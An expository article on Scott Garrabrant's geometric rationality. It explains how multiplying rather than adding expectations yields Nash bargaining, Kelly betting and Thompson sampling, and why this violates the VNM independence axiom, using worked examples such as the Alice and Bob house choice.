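# Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality and its rejection of the independence axiom

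## Expected utility, the independence axiom and Garrabrant's proposal

Geometric rationality is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. In the standard theory, an agent scores every possible result, weights each score by its probability and adds up the weighted scores. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, argued in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a sequence of eight posts on the online forum LessWrong, that agents should often multiply where the standard theory adds. He uses the name for a family of methods that multiply in this way. The family includes Nash bargaining, which divides gains between parties, Kelly betting, which sets the size of stakes, and Thompson sampling, which picks among actions whose value is uncertain. Garrabrant says it "arguably" includes Bayesian updating too.

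Some of these methods conflict with the standard theory because they recommend tossing a coin between two options when the agent could simply pick either one. An agent that follows the standard theory may be indifferent to such a coin toss but never strictly prefers it. Garrabrant therefore has to give up one of the standard theory's assumptions, and he gives up the independence axiom.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

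The objects of choice in the standard theory are lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize, and a lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) asked what an agent's preferences between lotteries must be like if the agent is to count as maximizing expected utility. Write A ⪯ B when the agent likes B at least as much as A. Their conditions, the VNM axioms, are these:

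- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A.
- Transitivity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
- Continuity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: for any C and any probability p below 1, A ⪯ B if and only if pC + (1−p)A ⪯ pC + (1−p)B.

By the VNM theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(Oᵢ).

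The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how utilities are derived. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. By continuity, some lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good to the traveller as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. Independence then lets us replace Bangkok with the 3/4 lottery wherever Bangkok is a prize in a larger lottery, without making the larger lottery better or worse. This reduces every lottery over the three cities to a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, whose chance of Cardiff is the original lottery's expected utility. Without independence, the substitution is not justified and the proof fails.

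The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, and the numbers still represent the same traveller's preferences. In general, u and a·u + b represent the same preferences for any positive a and any b, so utilities have no natural zero or unit. For the same reason, we can't use the theorem to compare one person's utilities with another's.

Suppose a coin toss decides where the traveller goes. Heads means Cardiff, and tails means whichever of Amsterdam and Bangkok the traveller has booked beforehand. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, independence requires booking Bangkok, because heads leads to Cardiff either way. In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais constructed a case in which many people violate independence. One of 100 tickets decides the prize. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky one pays nothing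 on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. Now let tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in either option. Many people then take the risky one, although the two options still pay the same as each other on every ticket that changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people find independence compelling in the abstract and still see nothing irrational in these choices.

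The result about coin tosses takes two lines. Let O* be the best outcome in a lottery L. Then

EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(Oᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ u(O*) = u(O*),

since no outcome in L has a higher utility than O* and the probabilities sum to 1. An expected utility maximizer thus likes O* at least as much as L, and cannot strictly prefer L to everything in it.

Someone who ranks options by the product of people's expected values can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. Suppose two people want the same indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either person yields a product of 0. Flipping a fair coin for it gives each person an expected value of 1/2, for a product of 1/4. The coin flip therefore ranks strictly above both of its outcomes, and by the inequality above, no utility function over those two outcomes can represent that ranking.

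### Dutch books

Defenders of the axioms often appeal to the Dutch book, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together leave the agent with a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example. An agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. It will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the statement is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent has spent $1.02 to get $1. The bookmaker did not need to know whether the statement was true, so the fault seems to lie in the agent's beliefs.

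Similar arguments apply to preferences. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C violates transitivity. It will pay to trade A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up with what it started with but less money.

Suppose an agent violates independence by preferring B to A but preferring the mixture pC + (1−p)A to the mixture pC + (1−p)B. It starts with the mixture containing B and pays a penny to exchange it for the one containing A. If C comes up, the agent has C and is a penny poorer. If not, it has A and pays another penny to switch to B. Either way, it ends up with what its original mixture would have given it, minus one or two pennies. The argument assumes that once C has been ruled out, the agent chooses between A and B as if C had never been possible. Garrabrant challenges this assumption.

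Even for beliefs, a sure loss does not by itself establish irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the agent may never meet a clever bookmaker and can always refuse to bet. Beliefs that expose the agent to a sure loss would also give it a sure gain if the bookmaker took the other side of each bet. A Dutch book is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the agent's attitudes than of future losses, and it is evidence of a flaw only if the agent had reason to accept every trade.

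### The geometric expectation

Take a quantity f with values f(x) that are never negative, and let P(x) be the probability of each x. The arithmetic expectation E and the geometric expectation G are

E[f] = Σ P(x) · f(x)

G[f] = Π f(x)^P(x)

The geometric expectation G is the product of the values, each raised to the power of its probability, so improbable values have less influence. When n values are equally likely, G is their geometric mean, the n-th root of their product. A gamble that pays 100 or 25 with equal probability has an arithmetic expectation E of 62.5 and a geometric expectation of √100 × √25 = 50. G is never larger than E, and the two are equal only when all the values are the same. If any outcome with positive probability, however small, is worth zero, G is zero.

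Doubling all the values doubles G, so the ranking of options does not depend on the unit, but it can depend on where zero is set. If only the winnings count, the gamble above has a G of 50 and loses to a sure 55. If the agent already owns 1,000 and counts that too, the sure option has a G of 1,055 and the gamble has a G of √(1,100 × 1,025), or about 1,061.8, so the gamble wins. The arithmetic expectation favors the gamble in both cases. VNM utilities have no fixed zero, so anyone who wants to take their geometric expectation must get a zero from another source, and the formula does not apply to outcomes below it.

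Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln G[f] = Σ P(x) · ln f(x) = E[ln f].

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so maximizing G[f] and maximizing the expected logarithm recommend the same choices. Garrabrant prefers to speak of the geometric expectation because, for an amount of dollars, it is also in dollars, whereas he says he doesn't know what a "log dollar" would be. Nobody would define x × y as e^(ln x + ln y), although the two are equal, and he thinks the detour through logarithms makes a simple operation look complicated. This is part of his explanation for why expected logarithms keep turning up in bargaining, betting and information theory. A later essay, *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?*, agrees that mathematically equivalent formulas need not encode the same intuitions.

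The equivalence also limits how far the proposal departs from expected utility theory. An agent that maximizes the geometric expectation of one quantity, such as its wealth, has the logarithm of wealth as its utility function and satisfies all four VNM axioms as long as its wealth cannot fall to zero. The agent can violate independence only when it multiplies several expectations together, as in the case of the two people and the prize.

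### Averaging over beliefs

Garrabrant's plainest contrast between the two averages concerns beliefs. An agent thinks one of two worlds is real, with prior probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. It has learned nothing new and has to settle on a probability q for the first world. Obviously q should stay at 60 percent. But suppose the agent arrives at q by maximizing the probability it assigns to the true world, averaged over its prior. The arithmetic average is

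0.6q + 0.4(1−q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which keeps rising until q = 1. The agent ends up certain of the likelier world and ignores the other. The geometric average is q^0.6 × (1−q)^0.4. At q = 1 it is zero, because the agent would then assign nothing to a world that has a 40 percent chance of being real. It peaks where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1−q), and that is at q = 0.6.

If an irrelevant detail, such as a coin flip that nobody looks at, splits the likelier world in two, the prior becomes 30, 30 and 40 percent. The arithmetic maximizer then moves all its confidence to the 40 percent world, though it has learned nothing about the question it started with. The geometric maximizer stays at 30, 30 and 40. Garrabrant describes these advantages of the geometric rule in political terms, as proportional representation and resistance to gerrymandering.

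He concedes that nobody recommends the arithmetic rule for beliefs, but says that people do recommend it for wealth and welfare. The example does not single out the geometric average, because choosing q to minimize the expected squared error also gives 0.6. So does any other proper scoring rule, meaning a way of grading forecasts that rewards reporting one's actual probabilities.

Garrabrant recovers Bayesian updating on an observation X by maximizing the same geometric average, subject to X having probability at least b, and letting b approach 1 from below. He doesn't set b to exactly 1 because every candidate would then score zero.

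### Origin and disclaimers

Garrabrant had wanted to write the sequence for months but was putting it off to find firmer theoretical grounds. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its head, Samuel Bankman-Fried, had been active in effective altruism, a movement that Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) traces to Peter Singer's application of utilitarianism to world hunger. Garrabrant saw a community that wanted guidance, so he stopped looking for firmer grounds and wrote the posts in about a week. The sequence began on 21 November. He thought effective altruists needed a reason not to let one enormous calculation, such as one about the amount of matter in the universe, override everything else they cared about.

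Garrabrant also suspects in the sequence that natural selection favoured geometric habits in humans. His reason is similar to why, over enough rounds of betting, people who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money. As signs of this, he mentions that people tend to avoid risk and tend towards probability matching, which means choosing options in proportion to how often each one succeeds, even though always choosing the best would earn more. He had not studied the data in depth, called for someone else to do so, and described his own case as far from sound. The idea remains a hypothesis, and other explanations of risk aversion would fit both observations as well.

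If people do lean that way, something must have drawn Garrabrant's readers away from it, and his last post suggests four possible causes. The first is the expectation that the world will end soon, which leaves few rounds for long-run growth to matter. The second is a belief that failure is likely, which makes long shots attractive. The third is utility theory, which rules out strictly preferring a coin toss to both of its outcomes. The fourth is concern with astronomically large stakes. Someone who adds a little to a vast total is like the gambler who already owns 1,000. The logarithm is almost a straight line over such a small change, so adding and multiplying lead to nearly the same choices. Garrabrant objects that this treats the rest of the total as fixed, when people who reason alike will often decide alike and so move the total together.

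Garrabrant ends by admitting, "I don't have the math." He writes that several of the posts were propaganda and passed over flaws, such as the question of where the zero points come from. That omission is serious because moving the zero can reverse a choice. He says he is offering a reaction to a flawed theory and a gesture towards a possible alternative, not a unified theory. He adds that readers can do the right thing without the math. Three years later, in December 2025, *unpacking geometric rationality*, an explainer on the same forum, noted that he had not written much there about the subject recently.

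## How geometric averaging yields Nash bargaining, Kelly betting and Thompson sampling

### Nash bargaining

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) starts from the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which you choose for a group without knowing which member you are. You also don't know how your choice will turn out. A utilitarian averages arithmetically over both uncertainties, computing each person's expected utility and then averaging across people, weighted by your chance of being each one. An egalitarian computes the same expected utilities but maximizes the lowest one.

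Utilitarians and egalitarians both have to compare utilities between people, which the VNM theorem gives no way to do. The utilitarian needs a common unit, and the egalitarian also needs a zero point for each person. Garrabrant uses two Sesame Street characters to show how much the choice of units matters. Cookie Monster gets a bazillion units of utility from every cookie, so a utilitarian gives him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and never gets more than a bazillionth of a unit, so an egalitarian devotes nearly everything to him. Changing the units of either character's utility would remove his outsized influence on the group's choice.

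Garrabrant's way out is to average arithmetically over the world and geometrically over who you are. If pᵢ is your chance of being person i, you choose the option with the highest value of

Π E[uᵢ]^pᵢ.

This is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, extended to parties of unequal weight. Doubling one person's utilities multiplies every option's score by the same factor, 2^pᵢ, so the choice doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. It still depends on the weights and on where each person's zero point is set.

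Suppose Ann and Ben both want an indivisible prize, which is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and you are equally likely to be either. If Ann gets it with probability t, their expected utilities are 10t and 1−t. The utilitarian gives Ann the prize outright. The egalitarian sets 10t equal to 1−t, which gives Ann a 1/11 chance. The Nash solution maximizes the product 10t(1−t), which is highest at t = 1/2, so it chooses a fair coin flip, worth 5 to Ann and 1/2 to Ben. If we then measure Ann's utility in units of 5 and Ben's in units of 1/2, the prize is worth 2 to each of them and the coin flip is worth 1 to each, so the egalitarian also chooses the coin flip. All lotteries now tie for the utilitarian, so the coin flip is among the best options there too.

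Garrabrant shows that some choice of units always does this, provided that lotteries are available and that everyone can get positive utility at once. Let A be the Nash solution, and rescale so that everyone's expected utility under A is 1. Suppose some option B had a higher average, 1+ε. Mix a small probability t of B into A, and person i's expected utility becomes 1 + t(uᵢ(B) − 1). Because the logarithm has slope 1 at 1, the average logarithm starts to rise at the rate

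Σ pᵢ(uᵢ(B) − 1) = ε.

But A already has the highest average logarithm, so no such B exists, and A is a utilitarian choice. A is also an egalitarian choice, because raising one person above 1 without pushing anyone below 1 would lift the average above 1, which is impossible.

The result is older than Garrabrant's post. Rachmilevitch, in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023), credits Lloyd Shapley with proving in 1969 that the Nash solution is the only one that does not depend on the units of utility and that, for some choice of units, is both utilitarian and egalitarian. With two people, the Nash solution also lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian choices. Ann's 1/2, for example, lies between the utilitarian 1 and the egalitarian 1/11. With three people, it may not. If the prize is worth 10, 6 and 1 to three people, the person who values it at 6 expects 2 from the Nash solution, nothing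 from the utilitarian choice and about 0.8 from the egalitarian one.

Garrabrant at first overstated how far the agreement between egalitarian and utilitarian solutions singles out the Nash solution. Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments whether the post showed uniqueness, and Garrabrant replied with a counterexample. Three people are equally likely. The first can have any utility up to 1, and the other two can have any b and c with b² + c² ≤ 1. If we scale the first person's utility down far enough, that person is always the worst off, so an egalitarian solution only has to give them their maximum. Almost any split between the other two is then egalitarian, and suitable units make it utilitarian as well. The Nash solution is only one of these splits, the one where b = c.

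The point is again unique if egalitarianism also requires everyone to have the same utility. We can scale that utility to 1. Since the point is a utilitarian choice, no option has an average utility above 1. The average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so no option has an average logarithm above 0. The point's average logarithm is exactly 0, which is the maximum, so it is the Nash solution.

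A utilitarian need not accept these units, because we find them only after finding the Nash solution. Someone who thinks the prize really benefits Ann ten times as much will still give it to her. The argument is for people who have no such comparison, though Garrabrant adds that even those who have one might prefer Nash bargaining because it is fair.

### Where to put the zero

Suppose two people must choose between outcomes that give them utilities of (4, 4) and (1, 9). Multiplying the utilities favors (4, 4), by 16 to 9. Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change either person's preferences, but the outcomes become (14, 14) and (11, 19), and the second now wins by 209 to 196. A utilitarian prefers the second outcome in both cases because its sum is larger. In general, (z+a)(z+b) = z² + z(a+b) + ab, so as z grows, the ranking depends more on the sum a+b and less on the product ab. The choice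 of zero points therefore determines how strongly the rule favors equal outcomes.

Garrabrant suggests that the zero should describe an achievable default world, so that everyone can do at least that well at the same time. He adds that "boundaries" might help to define it, and seems to have in mind *«Boundaries», Part 1*, a LessWrong essay from four months earlier. In bargaining theory, the zero is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail. According to the essay, this often depends on the talks themselves, since someone who makes threats during a negotiation may be arrested instead of going home. A boundary such as a fence, a firewall or a national border can protect what lies behind it, and so give each party something fixed to fall back on. The essay offers this as a research idea and doesn't explain how to derive a numerical zero from a boundary.

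Nash bargaining is harder to apply when the parties are not people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider it as a way to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. The theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and the zero from which each theory's gains are measured has to be chosen some other way. Candidates include the worst available result for each theory, the result of doing nothing, and a lottery that lets each theory dictate the choice with a probability equal to your confidence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for a zero that gives satisfactory answers. They tentatively conclude that bargaining does worse than at least one version of maximizing expected moral value.

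*Geometric UDT* (2025), an essay on bargaining between hypotheses about what humans value, sets each hypothesis's zero point at what it would get if the agent just updated on its evidence and acted. This still causes a problem when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. If neither may fall below its zero point, both must stay there, and the product is zero for every permitted option. The rule then gives no reason to prefer even a change that benefits every other hypothesis and leaves these two unaffected.

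### Kelly betting

Money has a more obvious zero, at least once a gambler has decided what counts as wealth. Suppose you have $100 and can bet any part of it, at even odds, on a coin that you think has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Betting everything on heads maximizes your expected wealth, at $120, but leaves a 40 percent chance of losing it all, whereas a Kelly bettor would stake $20.

Garrabrant derives the $20 bet by dividing your money between two possible selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails, in proportion to their probabilities. The heads self bets its $60 on heads, and the tails self bets its $40 on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads. You end up with $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails. Betting all $100 on heads would mean that the heads self had taken the tails self's $40.

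The same answer comes from Nash bargaining between the two selves, if each cares about the wealth in its own world. A net bet of b on heads has a geometric expectation of

(100+b)^0.6 × (100−b)^0.4,

which peaks at b = 20 with a value of about $102. A bet of $50 has a higher expected wealth, $110, but a geometric expectation of less than $97, so by this measure it is worse than not betting at all.

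Similarly, two Kelly bettors with equal wealth make the same net bet whether they bet separately or pool their money and average their beliefs. Suppose Kelly and Marge each have $100 and can bet on a coin flip at even odds. Kelly thinks heads is 90 percent likely and stakes $80 on it, while Marge thinks tails is 80 percent likely and stakes $60 on that, which leaves a net $20 on heads. If they pooled their $200 and averaged their beliefs, they would put heads at 55 percent, and their Kelly bet would also be $20 on heads.

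If the coin lands heads, Kelly has $180 and Marge has $40. Their shares of the total started equal and are now 9/11 and 2/11. Bayesian updating gives the same fractions for two hypotheses that start out equally likely and assign heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Wealth moves toward the better forecaster exactly as credence moves toward the better hypothesis, so Kelly's opinion has more weight in the next round's pooled bet.

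The standard argument for Kelly betting relies on many rounds. Someone who stakes everything on each toss of the 60 percent coin has an expected wealth of more than $3,800 after 20 tosses, but only about one chance in 27,000 of having any money left. A Kelly bettor who gets the typical 12 heads and 8 tails ends with about $150. This argument hardly applies to a gambler who will bet only once. Garrabrant's argument applies to a single bet, but it depends on the premise that a self who may never exist already owns part of the money. A gambler who denies that premise can stake everything without treating anyone unfairly. Kelly betting is compatible with all four VNM axioms, so it doesn't by itself force a choice between the premise and expected utility theory.

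### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is for agents that learn by trial. Each day the agent takes an action and gets a reward, and it has several hypotheses about which actions pay best. In Garrabrant's toy model it cares only about the current day's reward. Let μ be its current probability distribution over hypotheses, m(h) the best action if hypothesis h is true, and p the agent's randomized choice of action. Garrabrant's version of the rule is to choose p so as to maximize

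G_h∼μ [ P_a∼p (a = m(h)) ],

the geometric expectation, over hypotheses, of the probability of taking the best action. The calculation is the one that kept q at 60 percent in the example about beliefs, and here it makes the agent choose each action with the probability that it is the best one. With an arithmetic average instead, the agent would always take the action most likely to be the best. Garrabrant calls that rule plurality.

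Randomizing keeps the agent from getting stuck. Suppose a hypothesis is right about everything except that it predicts wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action, which is in fact safe and sometimes the best. If the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight and chooses by maximizing expected reward or by plurality, it will avoid the action forever and never see the evidence that would prove the hypothesis wrong.

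A common remedy is to act at random with some small probability. If that probability stays fixed, the agent never stops making random mistakes. If it shrinks as 1/t on day t, a hypothesis that predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on can survive. The chances of a random action on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which leaves a 29 percent probability that the agent acts at random on none of them. Thompson sampling concentrates its experiments where the hypotheses differ. Garrabrant sketches an argument that its probability of acting correctly approaches 1, provided that the true hypothesis starts with some positive probability and the best action is better than the others by a definite margin. The model also assumes that the agent survives its experiments, but if the wolves are real, the first experiment may kill it.

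*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes Thompson sampling as widely used and backed by solid guarantees, but calls the way it balances exploring against exploiting a mystery. The paper also recasts the method as an optimization based on regret, the reward lost by not taking the best action. Garrabrant's formula reproduces what the method does, but so would one based on squared error, just as with beliefs. The success of Thompson sampling is therefore weak evidence for geometric averaging in particular.

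One reader of Garrabrant's post found a case where Thompson sampling behaves absurdly. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. Each day you may guess the combination, for a reward of 10 if you are right and 1 if you are wrong, or pass, for a reward of 9. You learn as much by passing as by guessing. If each combination is a separate hypothesis, the best action under each hypothesis is to guess its combination, and passing is best under none. Thompson sampling therefore guesses, with one chance in a million of being right, and earns barely more than 1 on average when it could have earned 9. The reader noted that plurality has the same problem, so the fault can't lie in the geometric average.

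Garrabrant agreed that Thompson sampling contains two separate ideas. The first is to find the best action under each hypothesis, and the second is to combine the hypotheses with a geometric average. An agent could use the second without the first by maximizing the geometric average of expected reward across hypotheses. With the zero set at no reward, passing would score 9 and guessing at random about 1, so the agent would pass. But its choices would again depend on where it set the zero. Finding the best action under each hypothesis first avoids this, because the quantity to average is then a probability, which has a natural zero. However, the rule then ignores an option that is nearly the best under every hypothesis but the best under none.

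### The boundary between the two averages

The reader pointed out that the agent can also open the suitcase sensibly by treating the unknown combination as chance within a single hypothesis. The agent then averages arithmetically over combinations, and it passes. The only change is where the agent switches from arithmetic to geometric averaging. All three methods average arithmetically within a party, whether that is a person or a hypothesis, and geometrically across parties. Garrabrant calls the line between the two the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means.

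Garrabrant says the parts within a party may exploit each other, since only their total counts. If the parties are too large, the problems with the wolves and Cookie Monster return. With parties that are too small, the agent may choose actions in proportion to their utilities and never really maximize anything. Garrabrant thinks the right place to draw the boundaries depends on context, and he offers no rule for finding it. Some commenters proposed using commensurability, adding where the parts share a currency and would willingly make sacrifices for one another, and multiplying where they don't. One of them found this natural for a person's competing drives but odd for the hypotheses in one person's head. Another was happy to treat different ways of understanding the world as incommensurable too.

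Garrabrant's own example shows how much depends on the answer. Two thirds of you wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. You may be in any of five worlds, and an hour of effort in world i does i times as much good as an hour in world 1. Let pᵢ be the share of your time that you would spend on saving the world if you found yourself in world i. If the wish to play games is one party that cares about total playing time across the worlds, Nash bargaining maximizes

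(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3).

The best plan is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

Garrabrant thinks this misdescribes the wish to play. The part of him that wants to play wants to do so in this world, and playing in another world wouldn't satisfy it. So he splits it into five parties, one for each world, each with a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1−pᵢ. The wish to save the world remains a single party because it applies equally to all five worlds.

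The new solution follows because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. If S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅, then ten copies of S and the five numbers 10i(1−pᵢ) always add up to 150. The geometric mean of these fifteen numbers is therefore at most 10, and it reaches 10 only when they all equal 10, which happens when pᵢ = (i−1)/i. You spend none of your time saving the world in world 1, half in world 2, two thirds in world 3, three quarters in world 4 and four fifths in world 5. You still keep a fifth of your time for games in world 5, where your effort does the most good.

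Drawing one very large party has the opposite effect. Someone who adds a little to a vast total should choose almost as if maximizing the arithmetic expectation, as with astronomically large stakes. On its own, a sure 40 has a geometric expectation of 40, while an even chance of 100 or nothing has one of 0. When each is added to a million, the geometric expectations become 1,000,040 and almost 1,000,050, so the gamble is better.

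Garrabrant replies that people who reason alike will move the total together, but this holds only if they also share the same luck. Suppose 10,000 donors to a fund of 50,000 each face this choice. If they all take the sure 40, the fund grows to 450,000. If they all gamble on one coin, it ends at 1,050,000 or 50,000, with a geometric expectation of about 229,000, which is less than 450,000, so they should take the sure 40. If each donor tosses a separate coin, the fund will almost certainly end up near 550,000, so they should gamble. Garrabrant accepts that independent luck can restore the arithmetic answer in this way.

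Garrabrant also objects to the argument when the total is taken across possible worlds. Anyone who cares about the total number of paperclips in all branches of the universe has already chosen to add the branches up. They could instead multiply across branches, as with the five video-game players, and then plenty in one branch would not make up for nothing in another. He allows that some people may really care about the sum, but he suspects that more have misjudged what they want, because sums are easier to think about than products.

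## Why the rule breaks the independence axiom, and whether that is a mistake

### The formal rule

To show which axiom fails, Garrabrant gives a definition that he considers good enough for that purpose only. Take a set of utility functions U, each with values between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution P that gives each of them a weight. An agent is geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries as follows:

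L ⪯ M if and only if G_U∼P [ E_O∼L U(O) ] ≤ G_U∼P [ E_O∼M U(O) ].

Each utility function belongs to one party, so this is Nash bargaining with the zero points already built into the utility functions.

If P puts all its weight on a single utility function, there is nothing to multiply, so the agent maximizes expected utility. A VNM agent whose utilities fit between 0 and 1 is therefore also geometrically rational, but a geometrically rational agent need not satisfy the VNM axioms.

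Kelly betting satisfies independence too, since it maximizes the expected value of a single utility function, the logarithm of wealth.

A bettor who can lose everything mainly violates the continuity axiom. No mixture of ruin and $1 million is exactly as good as a sure $1, because any chance of ruin makes the geometric expectation 0, and without that chance it is $1 million. The bettor violates independence only by creating ties. Mixing the same chance of ruin into two lotteries gives both a geometric expectation of 0, even if one was better before, but it never makes the worse one better. The bettor can remove these ties by comparing the chances of ruin first and using expected logarithms only when those chances are equal. That rule satisfies independence but still violates continuity.

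With two or more parties, mixing in a third lottery can reverse a preference outright.

### Alice and Bob

In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is about to buy a house and live in it for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the ones below are illustrative. Alice and Bob have equal weight, so we can rank the options by the product of their utilities, since taking the square root would not change the ranking.

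| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

If California is not an option, the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. A lottery that gives Atlanta with probability t and Boston otherwise scores (0.5 + 0.5t)(0.5 − 0.3t). This peaks at about 0.267 when t = 1/3, so the couple prefers that lottery to either city.

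Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Bob gets the job. If he does, they will go to California, but they have to choose a fallback. With Boston as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9, for a product of 0.45. With Atlanta, Alice's is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.84, for a product of 0.504. Atlanta is now better than Boston, and also better than any lottery between the two. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference, which independence forbids. With these utilities, the reversal happens once the chance of California exceeds one in eight.

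The preference reverses because a product responds to proportional changes. Without California, choosing Atlanta over Boston doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's by 60 percent, so the product falls (2 × 0.4 is less than 1). With California likely, the same choice raises Alice's expected utility by 20 percent and lowers Bob's by less than 7 percent, so the product rises. Bob's proportional loss is smaller because the chance of California already gives him a high expected utility.

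### The Dutch book and the updateless reply

This seems to expose the couple to the same Dutch book as anyone who violates independence. They would pay a penny to change the fallback from Boston to Atlanta and, if the job fell through and they compared the two cities afresh, another penny to change it back. Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind, called money pumps, to defend each axiom of expected utility theory.

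Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the second trade. They are updateless, meaning that they follow the policy that looked best before they knew about the job, and they still count the chance of California after losing it. Bob does so well in the worlds where he gets the job that he can accept a loss in this one. If a fallback is worth a to Alice and b to Bob, the couple still scores it as (0.4 + 0.2a)(0.8 + 0.2b). This ranks fallbacks the same way as (a + 2)(b + 4), under which Atlanta still scores higher, 12.6 to 11.25. Being updateless therefore has the same effect as moving Alice's zero point down by 2 and Bob's down by 4.

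The reply gives up the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which Bradley and Stefánsson call consequentialism in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. A couple could keep this principle and still avoid the sure loss if they foresaw that they would switch back to Boston and so refused the first trade. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires such foresight. But it leaves the couple with a policy worth 0.45 when one worth 0.504 was available. They would also have a reason to sign for a house in Atlanta before hearing about the job, since the news would lead them to a choice they now think is worse. An updateless couple gets the 0.504 and has no reason to avoid the news.

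If the job falls through, Bob has to live in Atlanta, which is worth only 0.2 to him. The job was meant to make up for this, but he didn't get it. Garrabrant extends the argument to a case where the couple had already accepted the job and never discussed a fallback, and then the money for it disappeared overnight. He says they might still choose Atlanta, because they would have chosen it if they had considered the possibility in advance. Bob can then be bound by a policy that he never agreed to.

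Bradley and Stefánsson defend keeping to the plan in a related case, where someone tosses a coin to decide who gets a prize. They argue that a chance can be good for a person in itself, even if they lose. Ignoring the result would take that benefit away, so honoring the result is best even after the coin has landed. The argument doesn't quite fit Bob, whose utility function gives no value to a chance that came to nothing. The couple, rather than Bob alone, must care how chances are shared, and Garrabrant does say that their preference for fairness extends to other possible worlds. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are among its ends, its behavior over a series of choices cannot show that it is irrational. On that view, the Dutch book doesn't refute Alice and Bob, though the view gives nobody else a reason to share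 their idea of fairness.

Giving the couple an ordinary utility function also shows why the pump fails. We weight Alice's utility by 1/0.6 and Bob's by 1/0.84, the inverses of what they expect from the chosen policy, and add the results. With these weights, the Nash solution is also a utilitarian choice. Atlanta scores about 1.90, Boston 1.43 and California 2.02. An expected utility maximizer with these scores would go to California if possible and otherwise to Atlanta, and would never pay to switch to Boston.

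However, the weights depend on which prospects were available. If California had never been possible, the couple's best lottery would have given Alice 0.667 and Bob 0.4, so the weights would have been 1.5 and 2.5. A unit of Bob's utility would then count for about 1.67 times as much as one of Alice's, compared with 0.71 times when California was likely. Atlanta and Boston both score 2 under the new weights, so a utility function permits the one-third lottery but gives no reason to prefer it to either city. The couple's choice of a single policy is consistent with expected utility maximization, and the violation of independence appears only when we compare their choices across different sets of prospects.

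### Adding the job to the outcomes

Some of Garrabrant's readers deny that the couple violates independence. They treat "Atlanta after Bob missed out on the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes, which may have different utilities. Similarly, if Bob promised Alice that they would move to Atlanta, Boston becomes a different outcome because choosing it would now upset her.

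The promise can't explain the case in which the couple never discussed a fallback. Including whether Bob got the job in the outcomes restores independence for any one probability of an offer, with the weights above as the utilities. But if the chance had been 10 percent instead of 80, Boston would have been the better fallback, by 0.275 to 0.266, even though Bob's missing out on the job is part of the outcome in both cases. To restore independence in general, the outcomes must also include how likely the job was.

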